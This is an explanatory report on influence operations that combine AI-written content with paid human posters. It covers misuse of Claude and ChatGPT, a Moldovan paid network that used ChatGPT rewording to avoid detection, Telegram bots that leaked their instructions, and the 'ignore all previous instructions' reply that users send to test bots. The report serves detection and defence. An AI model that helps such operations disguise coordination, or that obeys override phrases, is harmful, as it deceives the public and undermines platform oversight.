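# Influence operations that combine AI-generated content with paid human accounts: how they are found, proved and countered

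## What these operations are and why they combine AI text with paid people

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or why. Governments and political movements run them, as do marketing firms that sell them as a service. In a hybrid operation, the organisers use an AI model to write or edit the content and pay people to publish or spread it. These paid amplifiers post from their own accounts or from accounts they run for the job, and some of them do not know whom they work for. Because a person decides on each post, the accounts lack the usual signs of a bot, which is an account that software runs automatically.

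Social media platforms have looked for covert campaigns for about a decade. AI companies, which run models and can see how their customers use them, began to publish their findings in 2024.

### Hidden sponsors and true statements

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines these operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing the true identity or intentions of the people responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, which requires an intent to deceive or covertly influence but says only that operations "typically" conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination. It therefore covers cases such as the four users of Anthropic's Claude who wrote copy for RT and Sputnik, outlets whose Russian state ownership is public. Those users instead hid the source of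 particular claims, which they passed through a chain of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed. The narrower definition is easier to use for detection because evidence can settle whether someone concealed a sponsor or a purpose.

Neither definition requires the content to be false. In June 2026 OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) described ChatGPT users, probably in China, who prompted in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds to criticise US data centres. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they built on Americans' existing worries about energy prices and local impacts. An American who complains online that a data centre has raised her electricity bill is taking part in a debate, but if a team working for a government posts the same complaint in her voice, that is an influence operation. OpenAI thought the users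 were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working on behalf of provincial governments.

So fact-checking will not find these campaigns, and someone who spreads a false rumour because she believes it is not running one. The platforms' term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, also applies whether or not the content is true. It covers accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

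### One operation in five stages

An operation has five stages: commissioning, content production, distribution, payment and internal reporting. One case in Anthropic's 2026 report includes all five. A single Claude user ran a long campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, and Anthropic linked the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

**Commissioning** means setting a goal and engaging people to pursue it. Here the goal was to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide. The user built a doctrine file with this goal into a Claude persona called "Deadshot", so hundreds of sessions began from the same mission. The file also named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. AI companies rarely see this much about who an operation is for. Often the client works through a contractor, and the chat logs lead only to the contractor.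 Anthropic, for example, traced an "influence-as-a-service" network to a French advertising agency but could not confirm the agency's customers. Sales material is easier to find. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked the model to translate a list of services for unnamed clients that included a network of amplifiers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the same user's most ambitious project for Africa had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitch. Finding out whether a client signed requires a prosecutor with the power to seize documents or a leak to a journalist.

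**Content production.** Claude used the doctrine files and current events to produce intelligence-style briefs and human-rights reports, which the user issued under a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It also wrote complete testimony, with no mention of the Emirates, for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. An AI company sees this stage best, and may see it before anything is public. But operators can switch models, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker seeing anything. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

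The Emirati campaign had about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists. The platform can see the distribution stage best because it has login records and account creation dates as well as the posts, while journalists and outside researchers see only what is public. Anthropic writes that it loses visibility once an operation is live.

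Anthropic found that the Claude user funded the account network centrally. It presumably learned this from material that passed through Claude, because an AI company does not see bank transfers. Banks and payment firms do, but they can't tell a small payment for posting from any other until somebody explains it. Prosecutors can demand both the records and the explanation. A reporter who takes a paid posting job sees the money arrive, as a BBC journalist did inside the Moldovan network of 2024–2025.

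**Internal reporting.** Hired work needs supervision, so operators write reports to their superiors. The Emirati reports praised the network's apparent "independence" as its greatest strategic asset, which comes close to admitting in writing that the network was not independent. AI companies can see this reporting when operators use their models to write it. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT chiefly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so such reports are poor evidence of what a campaign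 achieved, though they are good evidence that a chain of command exists.

Anthropic does not say whether people operated the 300 Emirati accounts or, if so, who they were. AI companies often omit this information from what they publish, and it matters because detecting hired people requires different methods from detecting software.

### Kinds of account

| Kind | Who decides on each post | Whose identity the account shows | What it conceals |
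|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Software | Usually an invented one | That no person is posting |
| Fake persona run by hired staff | A paid worker under instructions | An invented person's | The worker and the sponsor |
| Second account of a real person | The owner, for pay | The owner's, or a variation on it | That one person is speaking twice, and for whom |
| Own account used knowingly for pay | The owner, often from supplied themes | The owner's | The payment and the sponsor |
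| Account of an unwitting participant | The worker | Often the worker's own | The sponsor, from the worker as well as the audience |

OpenAI's reports describe "Trolling Stone", a campaign that used hired personas to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as the alleged leader of a cult. A ChatGPT user in Pakistan pasted in the instructions he or she had received: every fake account was to post 20 times a day, and the sponsors wanted daily updates. Other people are paid to post from their own accounts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, mostly without saying so. Their accounts are genuine, though whether such undisclosed promotion counts as an influence operation is open to question. Some participants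 are unwitting. The "Dark Clark" operators used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to run a self-styled research centre with real employees in Latin America, and OpenAI's evidence indicates that these employees did not know they were working for a Russian group.

Real people and real identities are easy to confuse. A real person here is a human being who decides what to post, while a real identity is the name and biography of someone who exists. The workers in Pakistan were real people using invented identities. An operation can also use the identities of real people who take no part in it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed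 Reputations* that the institute listed real experts without their agreement.

Anthropic describes an odder combination in an operation it tied to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account. A check on identity documents would stop the workers in Pakistan but not a person who sells posts from her own profile, and a test for automation would stop neither.

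Most documented cases fall between the rows of the table. The Rybar user's comments appeared word for word on X and Telegram accounts with no declared tie to Rybar, but some of those accounts also posted material that ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached them. The owners may have been paid, or one operator may have controlled all the accounts. In Malaysia, a commercial platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts through "warm-up" software that made each one look like an established user's account before it was put to use, which makes them hard to classify as either bots or personas. Investigators do better to record what the evidence shows in each column than to choose a row early.

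### From troll farms to mixed operations

Paying people to post is much older than generative AI. Chinese authorities were hiring online commenters in the 2000s. The best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, employed staff who posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* notes that platforms have searched more actively for such campaigns since then. A troll farm needed enough people who could write passable English all day in different voices.

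OpenAI's May 2024 report was the first from an AI company to show how such groups used a language model. It covered five operations over three months. Two were Russian, Doppelganger, which spoofs news websites, and a cruder Telegram effort that OpenAI called Bad Grammar. The others were Spamouflage, a large Chinese network; an Iranian website; and a campaign by the Israeli firm STOIC, whose fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. The operators used AI to write comments and articles, translate text, invent names and biographies, and debug code. All five operations also posted material not made by AI, such as hand-written text and copied memes. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told NPR that the operators were "mixing the two" rather than abandoning human writing for AI (Michigan Public, *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia,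 China and Israel*).

None of the five rose above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure published by Brookings that investigators use to rate how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. A 2 means the operation was active on several platforms but did not spread into genuine communities. Nimmo's explanation was that operators could now generate content but would still struggle, as they always had, without a credible way to put it in front of people.

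### Cheap text, scarce accounts

Operations have an economic reason to combine AI text with paid people, because a model makes text nearly free but doesn't ensure that anyone sees it. One operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used a script named "fake_news_3.py" to request fabricated Bengali news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts. The total was at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts and channels that carried them.

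An account that others already follow and that a platform has no reason to suspect is still expensive. The clearest evidence comes from the Rybar case. The user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The best-performing tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The worst had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. Since the texts came from one batch, OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the AI origin of the words. The sample is small, and the tweets were not identical. View counts can also be inflated. The Malaysian platform had a setting for artificial views, and one request was for a million of them on the prime minister's account. Still, the wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1 between texts that cost the same to produce.

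Operators can buy accounts instead of hiring their owners. A Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which carried articles from a probably Russian operation, was originally called "Farmtown5". But a paid amplifier has friends, habits and a local reputation, which a bought account lacks. Operators can also distribute their content through established media instead of hiring amplifiers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. "Dark Clark", which had real employees and stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, is the only operation OpenAI has rated as high as Category 5.

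AI has also made paid staff cheaper to manage. At a radio station in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required political loyalty. The operator then scored staff articles against a rubric and asked Claude which employees to keep. Using AI this way lets a small team supervise more paid staff, which makes combining them with AI text more attractive than the savings on text alone would suggest.

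### Whether agents will replace the paid people

Some investigators expect these operations to stop using paid people. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting, on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials called it one of the first times that agents from such models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects more of this, and thinks agents can look more like human users. Meta also described automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention".

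The results so far are weaker than the engineering. One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and the agents' comments were not very successful at raising engagement. He called the project defensive research and denied that the firm runs influence campaigns, so he had some reason to play the results down. Agents can plausibly learn the patient, irregular posting that makes an account look human, and the Malaysian warm-up software already did a simple version of this. Gaining followers is harder to automate because other people have to choose to follow.

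If agents do overcome that, operations will be harder to detect. An operation without paid people has no wages for a bank to notice and no recruits who might talk to a reporter. If it also runs on an open-weight model, no AI company has logs of it, so the platform would have to find it almost alone.

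## A worked case: the paid posting network in Moldova, 2024–2025

Between November 2024 and September 2025, Russian-speaking organisers trained hundreds of Moldovans to post political content on TikTok and Facebook, and paid about 200 of them. They called the paid project InfoLider, usually written InfoLeader in English. It has the fullest public record of any hybrid operation. Reporters worked inside it under false names and recorded the instructions and pay, while outside researchers collected the posts, so anyone can compare the instructions with the posts.

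The organisers wanted to damage the governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), the pro-European party that President Maia Sandu founded, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The reporters linked the project to Ilan Shor, an oligarch who fled to Russia after a bank fraud conviction in Moldova and who controls the pro-Russian Victory Bloc from Moscow. They also linked it to Evrazia, a Russian non-profit associated with Shor, which the EU, the UK and the US had sanctioned for allegedly bribing Moldovans to vote in 2024 against joining the EU.

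The Moldovan weekly Ziarul de Gardă (ZdG) placed two reporters in the network, one after the other. Its *Kremlin’s Digital Army* (2025) covers Natalia Zaharescu's time there, and *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* covers Măriuța Nistor's. A BBC reporter got in separately, and Radio Moldova's *Russia-funded network bribing Moldovans in election interference plot, BBC finds* gives the BBC's main findings. The account data come from *Paid to post*, by Valentin Châtelet and Victoria Olari of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American research group.

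The BBC and ZdG may not have been inside the same network. Luigi's *Paid by Moscow to rig the elections*, an issue of a newsletter on undercover journalism, says they were. Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracararea Dezinformării, the Moldovan government's centre against disinformation, lists InfoLeader and the "Hackathon of Electoral Technologies", for people aged 18 to 35, as separate Evrazia programmes in *Tactici, tehnici și proceduri de manipulare folosite de Rusia* (2025), a report published five days after the election. The BBC reporter came in through the Hackathon. The two programmes had different coordinators but offered the same top wage through the same Russian bank, so they look like two branches of one organisation. An instruction that the BBC recorded may therefore never have reached the people ZdG met.

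### From a phone call to a paid job

Zaharescu got her place because Shor's organisation mistakenly kept her phone number on its list. She had infiltrated the organisation in 2024 as "Irina Zahar", and her newspaper had already published the story and exposed the alias. On 7 November 2024, four days after the second round of the presidential election, the Victory Bloc's central office phoned, thanked "Irina" for staying with the team and offered her free training in social networks.

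She wrote to a Telegram account with a Russian number. Its owner, "Eva Sergeevna", sent her a link to a group of 55 people called Training of Communication Activists. The managers, who called themselves curators, posted video tutorials during the day and usually held an audio call at about 8 p.m. The first members came from the town of Căușeni and from one district of the capital, Chișinău, and their instructor described them as a pilot for the whole country. One of their first tasks was to promote the bloc's unsuccessful candidate for mayor of Căușeni.

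A second training group opened in late December and grew to about 500 members. A fourth, which Nistor joined in April 2025 as "Ludmila", had 260. The curators did not discuss pay at first. They used the training to find out who would carry out tasks quickly and without arguing.

The organisers ran several training exercises. Over the New Year, members took part in a TikTok flash mob, filming themselves dancing to a set tune, with set hashtags and four on-screen slogans, such as "gas for one leu". The ten members with the most views won iPhones. On the morning of 14 January 2025, members were told without warning to share Shor's message of support for a woman whom Sandu was suing. A curator called Adam later explained that this was to measure how fast the group could react. On 23 January, members had to post that the mayor of Chișinău, Ion Ceban, had brought the city to the edge of bankruptcy.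 When some objected, Adam replied that this was not "an enthusiasts' club" and that anyone who disliked the work should leave the training.

The paid project opened at the end of January. On 5 February a caller invited Zaharescu to join and told her to send Eva Sergeevna the word "apple", which was common in Shor's organisation. The reply used emojis to promise "apples and candies" for completed tasks. On a later call, Adam said, "It is not paid by the Bloc, it is paid from Moscow." So these paid amplifiers knew at least where the money came from.

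In September 2025 the southern group's curator, "Mihail Alexandrovich", told staff that the organisers had called 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers, trained the willing ones and ended up with "more than 200" InfoLeaders. He wanted to encourage the staff, and he admitted that he did not remember the exact number. If he was roughly right, about one call in a hundred produced a paid poster. Recruiting on that scale took a large existing political organisation with phone lists and local branches. Operators without one would have to advertise, and advertisements are easier for outsiders to find.

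### Tasks, links and evening calls

The first InfoLeader message required members to publish original posts on a given political topic at least three times a week, share political posts once or twice a week, and post about a hobby at least once a week, on both Facebook and TikTok. The hobby posts were meant to make the accounts look like ordinary people's.

By June 2025, a curator was posting a task in a private Telegram channel about every two days, with instructions in Russian and Romanian. Each member adapted the text, published it on TikTok and as both a Facebook post and a Facebook Reel, and sent the three links to a Telegram chatbot. People then checked each link and approved or rejected it. Monthly pay depended on the number of approved links.

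The checkers had to watch for cheating. On a call on 7 July, Mihail Alexandrovich complained that some members had been reposting material from as early as February and submitting it as new work. Two weeks later he explained that "personal" posts, on subjects members chose themselves, still needed a political, social or news angle. The chatbot would reject meatball recipes. He also told everyone to reach 1,000 to 1,500 Facebook friends before election day, which shows that the curators understood how much an account's following mattered.

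ZdG describes "hundreds of accounts with fake identities, operated by real activists". Curators encouraged members to open work accounts under pseudonyms, and Adam advised each member to have three by February, accounts "you don't care about losing". Members had to give their full name, patronymic and phone number to register with the chatbot, so the curators held the real names of people who used pseudonyms on the platforms. A real person with a Moldovan phone and Moldovan habits ran each account. Adam said he wanted a bot farm that would work "not like bots, but as a personalized, conscious team" that nobody could recognise as a team.

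The network had separate groups for the south, centre and north of the country. Mihail Alexandrovich explained in August that some districts received a task two or three days after others, so a topic "warmed up" in the south could reappear in the north, apparently picked up by different people. The delay also makes posts from a single order harder to recognise by timing alone.

Alina Juc, who coordinated the recruits in the BBC investigation, also offered them 200 lei (about $12) an hour in cash to conduct informal polls in Chișinău and secretly record people who supported the pro-Russian opposition. She said the recordings could serve as proof of an unfair result if PAS won. DFRLab counted 797 posts in the network that mentioned polls of this kind.

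Journalists from NordNews, a Moldovan outlet, carried out a third infiltration. According to Moldova Live's *Five months undercover*, they spent five months in a network that Evrazia had set up, doing tasks for three pro-Russian parties or blocs.

### What the recruits were told about AI

Both the BBC and ZdG recorded instructions about using ChatGPT. On the first InfoLeader call, on 8 February 2025, the instructor recommended it for rephrasing the supplied texts so that members' posts would differ and read like personal messages. Radio Moldova reports that the BBC's group learned to use ChatGPT for social media posts and was told that "content attracts users if the image satirically reflects reality". The coordinators also warned the group against using too much AI, because the posts had to look "organic".

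The two pieces of advice guard against different means of detection. Identical wording is the easiest sign of coordination to find, and a language model can easily vary it. Obviously machine-made text would also give the recruits away, so they had to add something of their own. Besides the account, the paid person contributed judgement about what would pass as genuine.

The network also posted AI-generated images and videos. Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracararea Dezinformării describes a pattern in which they appeared close together in time, with identical sets of hashtags supplied by the coordinators.

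Nobody has published what share of the posts was AI-written. The reporters heard the advice but could not see how many members followed it, and DFRLab's published analysis covers hashtags, keywords and timing, not authorship. The share could be small, because many members were party activists with their own opinions and the supplied text often needed only slight changes. An estimate from the posts would be unreliable, since a sentence that a person wrote and ChatGPT reworded has no clear author. To the AI company, a request to rephrase three sentences about gas prices in Romanian would look like ordinary editing.

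### What a post cost

ZdG's second investigation contains both a wage scale and a pay record to compare it to, which is rare in this field. In May 2025 a curator called "Magda Semionovna" explained the scale to Nistor, using the example of a plan of 100 posts a month. The top rate was 3,000 lei, which the BBC put at $170. The table converts the other sums at the same rate and treats the crypto payment as dollars.

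| Basis | Pay | Posts | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 3,000 lei ($170) | 81–100 | $1.70–2.10 |
| Second band | 2,800 lei ($159) | 61–80 | $2.00–2.60 |
| Minimum | 600 lei ($34) | 30–40 | $0.85–1.15 |
| Nistor's record for June 2025 | 70 USDT ($70) | 26 approved | $2.70 |

By the end of June, the chatbot showed that Nistor had submitted 29 links, of which the checkers had approved 26 and rejected 3. On 11 July she received 70 USDT (Tether, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar), and on 13 September she received 60 USDT for her work in July. ZdG gives no link count for July, so a price per link can be calculated only for the first payment.

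She had 26 approved posts out of 100, below the 30% that the scale required for the minimum payment, yet she received about twice that minimum. The curators may have reduced her target because she had registered only on 7 June. A member on a July call also mentioned a figure of 60 links, and 26 out of 60 would have put her well above the threshold. The transfer is therefore evidence of what the organisers paid one new recruit, but it does not confirm that they followed the scale they offered.

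On 14 June Mihail Alexandrovich announced that pay for completing every task would rise by about 20%, from 2,500 to 3,000 lei, so posts from the spring probably cost less than the table suggests. Other posts may have cost more, since one coordinator spoke of sums of up to 5,000 lei a month, according to the Moldovan centre.

One task produced three links, so a single piece of content cost roughly $5 to $8 if the member posted it in all three places.

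Members received their money in euros on Moldovan bank cards, in crypto, or in roubles through Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank that serves the defence ministry. In March the curators asked Zaharescu for her identity details and Promsvyazbank account number, and she gave them the invented details from her 2024 assignment. A few days later they removed her from the group and deleted their conversations with her. Nistor told them she could not open an account at the bank, asked for crypto and stayed in the group.

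During training, Nistor refused every task to avoid adding propaganda to the internet. But to earn the transfer that proved the scheme was real, she later had to publish what the curators wanted. The BBC's staff published only a few posts, all factually correct.

### How many accounts, and how many views

DFRLab collected data from 253 accounts, which had published 28,708 posts. The posts drew 55,367,950 views, or about 1,930 each, and about 2.2 million likes.

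DFRLab lists at least 173 TikTok accounts, 59 on Facebook and 16 on Instagram. These add up to 248, five short of the published total, and DFRLab does not explain the difference. The gap is too small to matter for the averages. Radio Moldova attributes the 55 million views and 2.2 million likes to TikTok alone, whereas DFRLab gives them for all three platforms.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts with 23 million views by looking for activity that matched what its reporter saw on Telegram. The Moldovan centre reported at least 300 accounts on Facebook and TikTok. DFRLab chose its accounts by posting frequency, posting patterns and how well their content matched the narratives in the BBC and ZdG investigations.

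That selection method might have included a sincere opponent of PAS who posted constantly on the same themes, and it was more likely to miss network members who reworded everything and kept irregular hours. The accounts also look alike partly because likeness was a criterion for choosing them. For the same reason, DFRLab's finding that 27% of the posts mentioned PAS and 19% mentioned Sandu is weak evidence of how concentrated the tasks were.

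Compared with the inside record, the count of 253 accounts looks low. Two hundred members with one TikTok and one Facebook account each would have had 400 accounts, not counting spares. The Facebook figure looks especially low, since every task called for two Facebook links and one TikTok link. DFRLab notes that not all the recruits were active, which explains part of the shortfall. The other missing accounts were probably on Facebook and never found. The number of posts also suggests an undercount. The 253 accounts made 28,708 posts, or about 113 each over the whole period, which is little more than one member's plan for one month.

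Dividing the cost of a post by the average views gives a rough price for attention. At $1.70 a post it is about $0.90 per thousand views, and at Nistor's $2.70 it is about $1.40. The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- The organisers paid for every post in DFRLab's set. In fact the set includes posts from the unpaid training period, and members could exceed the number of links that earned money.
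- The rates from mid-2025 applied throughout.
- The views came from people outside the network. Members had orders to like and comment on one another's posts, and if each of the 253 accounts had viewed every post once, that would make up 13% of the average.
- Wages were the only cost. The curators' pay, the training, the link checkers and the iPhones are all missing.

The first three probably push the figure in different directions, and the fourth makes it too low, but the figure is good enough to show that the posting itself was cheap. At these prices, all 28,708 posts would have cost between $49,000 and $77,000. Even if 200 people had earned the top rate every month from February to September, wages would have totalled $272,000. *Kremli kaotatud lahing Moldovas* (2026), by Estonia's foreign intelligence service (Välisluureamet), cites public data to put Russia's whole campaign around the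 election at about $150 million. By that estimate, wages for online posting were less than 0.2% of the total.

### The traces the network left

The network gave itself away mostly because its curators had to supervise hired people. They needed to know who had done the work and how far it had spread, and outsiders could see how they measured this.

Members of the network could change the text of a post, but they had to copy the hashtags exactly. The curators admitted to planting spelling or grammatical errors in them to track a campaign's reach. These errors also help investigators, since hardly anyone else makes the same mistake in the same place. In the New Year flash mob, each hashtag appeared on only 22 to 27 posts. Later the curators seem to have noticed the risk and moved to generic tags such as "Moldova" and "Chisinau", which are almost useless to an investigator. One slogan, #glasulpoporului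 ("the voice of the people"), still appeared at least 3,180 times.

Posts also came in short bursts after each task. Bursts alone are weak evidence, because real people also post at once when something happens. DFRLab saw surges when the EU sanctioned Victoria Furtună and her Moldova Mare party, and again when the electoral commission cancelled the party's registration, but genuine supporters could have been reacting to either event. A better example in the ZdG record dates from 26 February 2025, when the curators brought up the resignation of Romania's president, Klaus Iohannis, and told members to demand that Sandu resign too. Iohannis had resigned on 10 February, so the news itself does not explain a wave of posts sixteen days later.

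Near-identical posting histories are harder to explain as coincidence. DFRLab compared two TikTok accounts and found the same sequence from their first days: the New Year dance, then Shor's message about the woman in the lawsuit, then the videos attacking Ceban. Two strangers could both post any one of these, but they are much less likely to post all three in the same order, which also matches the order of the tasks Zaharescu received. How to turn such similarity into a test with a known error rate is a general question about detection methods.

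DFRLab had monitored the network since January 2025 without relying on the reporters. In August, it described a push to accuse Sandu of interfering in Romania's election, which it inferred from public posts was coordinated. ZdG then supported that inference by reporting that the curators had ordered the push in July. DFRLab had not seen the order when it described the campaign.

The network's late pay may have left a trace in the platforms' data that nobody has yet reported. July's pay was weeks late, and the curators blamed the Victory Bloc, with which they shared an accounting department. Members wrote that they had families and no longer felt like working. In late August a message on Telegram announced that the project would stop for lack of money, but somebody deleted it within seconds. Adam stopped handing out assignments for ten days, until 10 September. The platforms' daily figures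 for these accounts should therefore show a dip with no political cause, whereas sincere campaigners don't usually go quiet together less than a month before an election.

### A change of party, and the removals

On 13 September, two weeks before the vote, Mihail Alexandrovich announced that the project had "new comrades and friends" in Moldova Mare. The electoral commission had refused to register several parties tied to Shor, and the Victory Bloc's protests in August had failed. The curators picked some members to promote Furtună and kept the others attacking PAS. Those promoting Furtună had to delete everything about the Victory Bloc from their accounts so that nobody could connect the two parties. When ZdG asked Furtună why a paid network was supporting her, she told the reporter to stop promoting PAS.

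DFRLab found that narratives once tied to the Victory Bloc came back under Moldova Mare's name with overlapping language and imagery. The clean-up also left evidence in the timing of the deletions. A platform that keeps deleted posts could look for accounts that removed posts about the same party in the same week, since ordinary voters who change their minds don't all delete their old posts at the same time.

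The 28,708 posts in DFRLab's data contain only 299 mentions of the new party, Moldova Mare, and 159 of Furtună, partly because DFRLab published on 24 September, eleven days after the switch. The network also spent far more effort attacking PAS than helping anyone, and even Shor appears in only 536 posts.

The platforms had removed most of the accounts by then. TikTok told the BBC that it had taken extra security measures before the election, and Meta did not respond. ZdG had published its first investigation on 4 September, and the BBC had shared its list with DFRLab, so outsiders had made much of the evidence available to the companies before the vote. PAS won with 50.2%. Mihail Alexandrovich had promised his members that their work would continue after the election, and similar clusters have appeared since. In a later campaign for governor of the Gagauzia region, Calmis, in *„Candidatul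 Moscovei” în Găgăuzia, promovat pe TikTok*, counted at least 30 newly created accounts with nearly identical content.

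## Finding paid people on a social platform

Reporters inside the Moldovan network could read the orders, but platform staff and outside researchers usually have only the accounts and their posts. Bot detection estimates whether software runs an individual account. Coordination detection looks for groups of accounts that act more alike than chance or shared interest explains. A paid amplifier passes bot detection almost by definition, since a person runs the account. Coordination detection can find paid amplifiers, but it also flags unpaid people who agree with one another.

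### What a bot detector measures

Most bot detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from accounts researchers have labelled as bots or humans and then score new ones. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) lists four groups of features that current detectors use: profile, content, timing and network. Profile features include the account's age, its biography and any long string of digits in its name. Content features cover repeated phrases, hashtags, links and emotional tone. Timing features describe the gaps between posts and the hours when the account is inactive, and network features describe its followers and the accounts it interacts with.

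Botometer-v4, a widely used detector for Twitter (now X), computes more than 1,000 such features. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) reports Botometer-v4's results on a collection of 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans. Its precision (the share of flagged accounts that were bots) was 0.93, and its recall (the share of bots that it flagged) was 0.91. Its F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.92. Training and test accounts came from the same collections, so a new kind of bot would probably escape detection more often.

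Suppose a woman sells posts from her own Facebook page. The page is ten years old and her school friends follow it. She types on a phone, makes her own mistakes and sleeps at night. All four groups of features correctly indicate that she is human, but the detector does not test whether anyone pays her. A paid person with a newly opened account looks more suspicious, but only in the way any new user does.

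Counts are uncertain even for real bots. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that bots were a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics. According to Axios, telling bots from legitimate users takes a lot of research. Vassar and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five accounts in some election discussions on X were bots. The two figures may describe different conversations, but an estimate like this also depends on where a detector's designers set the threshold for calling an account a bot.

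### The 686 accounts that Clemson found

Bot detection is good at finding networks like the one Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren describe in *Digital Yard Signs* (2024). They identified at least 686 accounts on X that had made more than 130,000 posts, the first on 23 January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives, supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. A language model wrote the posts, all of which were replies to real users.

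Linvill and Warren describe the posts that exposed the network, but not how they first noticed it. On 7 May 2024 one account replied to a senator by saying it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse less than most, which often added notes about its instructions to the text. One note confirmed that the post did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". Others mentioned saving kittens and a $2,000 tip, which matched a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published on his blog to make the model more obedient. The researchers could therefore identify the model and part of how the operators had set it up.

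The rest of the evidence came from the accounts' habits. They posted only replies, and did not answer when somebody replied to them. They had 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September their posts had drawn 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, about one reaction for every 23 posts. A paid person would leave only some of these traces.

| Trace in the Clemson network | Would a paid person leave it? |
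|---|---|
| Instructions and model disclaimers in the posts | Rarely, since anyone who reads a post before publishing would cut them |
| No answer to anyone who replies | Unlikely, unless the instructions forbid answering |
| Few followers, mostly fake | Not on an established account of her own |
| Creation dates that follow the growth of the campaign | Not on her own account, but yes on accounts she opens for the job |
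| Replies about sport as camouflage | Yes, as with the weekly hobby posts in Moldova |

Typing faster than a person can is another sign of software. The Insider reported that researchers studying a different network, active in US politics, found that its accounts had published a quarter of the posts at more than 200 words per minute. About 80% of those accounts were created in September and October 2024.

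DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that ordinary users test suspicious accounts by replying "ignore all previous instructions" with a new request, which some bots follow. The test works only on accounts that answer, so it would have failed on the 686 accounts Clemson identified. It also wouldn't identify paid people, who would just be puzzled by it.

### From single accounts to groups

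Coordination detection starts from the fact that hired people receive the same orders. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose a behaviour** that independent people seldom share, such as posting the same link, using the same rare hashtag, posting in the same two minutes or taking up the same topics in the same order.
2. **Link the accounts that share it.** Each account becomes a point in a network, and each pair that shares the behaviour gets a line between them, with a weight for how often.
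3. **Remove the links that chance explains.** Busy accounts coincide more often, so the weight has to allow for how much each account posts.
4. **Cluster what remains.** Software looks for groups whose members have many strong links to one another and few to anyone else.
5. **Review each group by hand**, reading the posts, the profiles and their history before anybody calls the group an operation.

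Step three is easy to get wrong because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a study of simulated campaigns on the messaging platform Telegram, corrects for this by dividing the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two accounts' total posts. Two accounts with 20 posts each and 10 matches score 0.5, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 100 matches score 0.1. Before this correction, large innocent channels ranked above the planted campaign.

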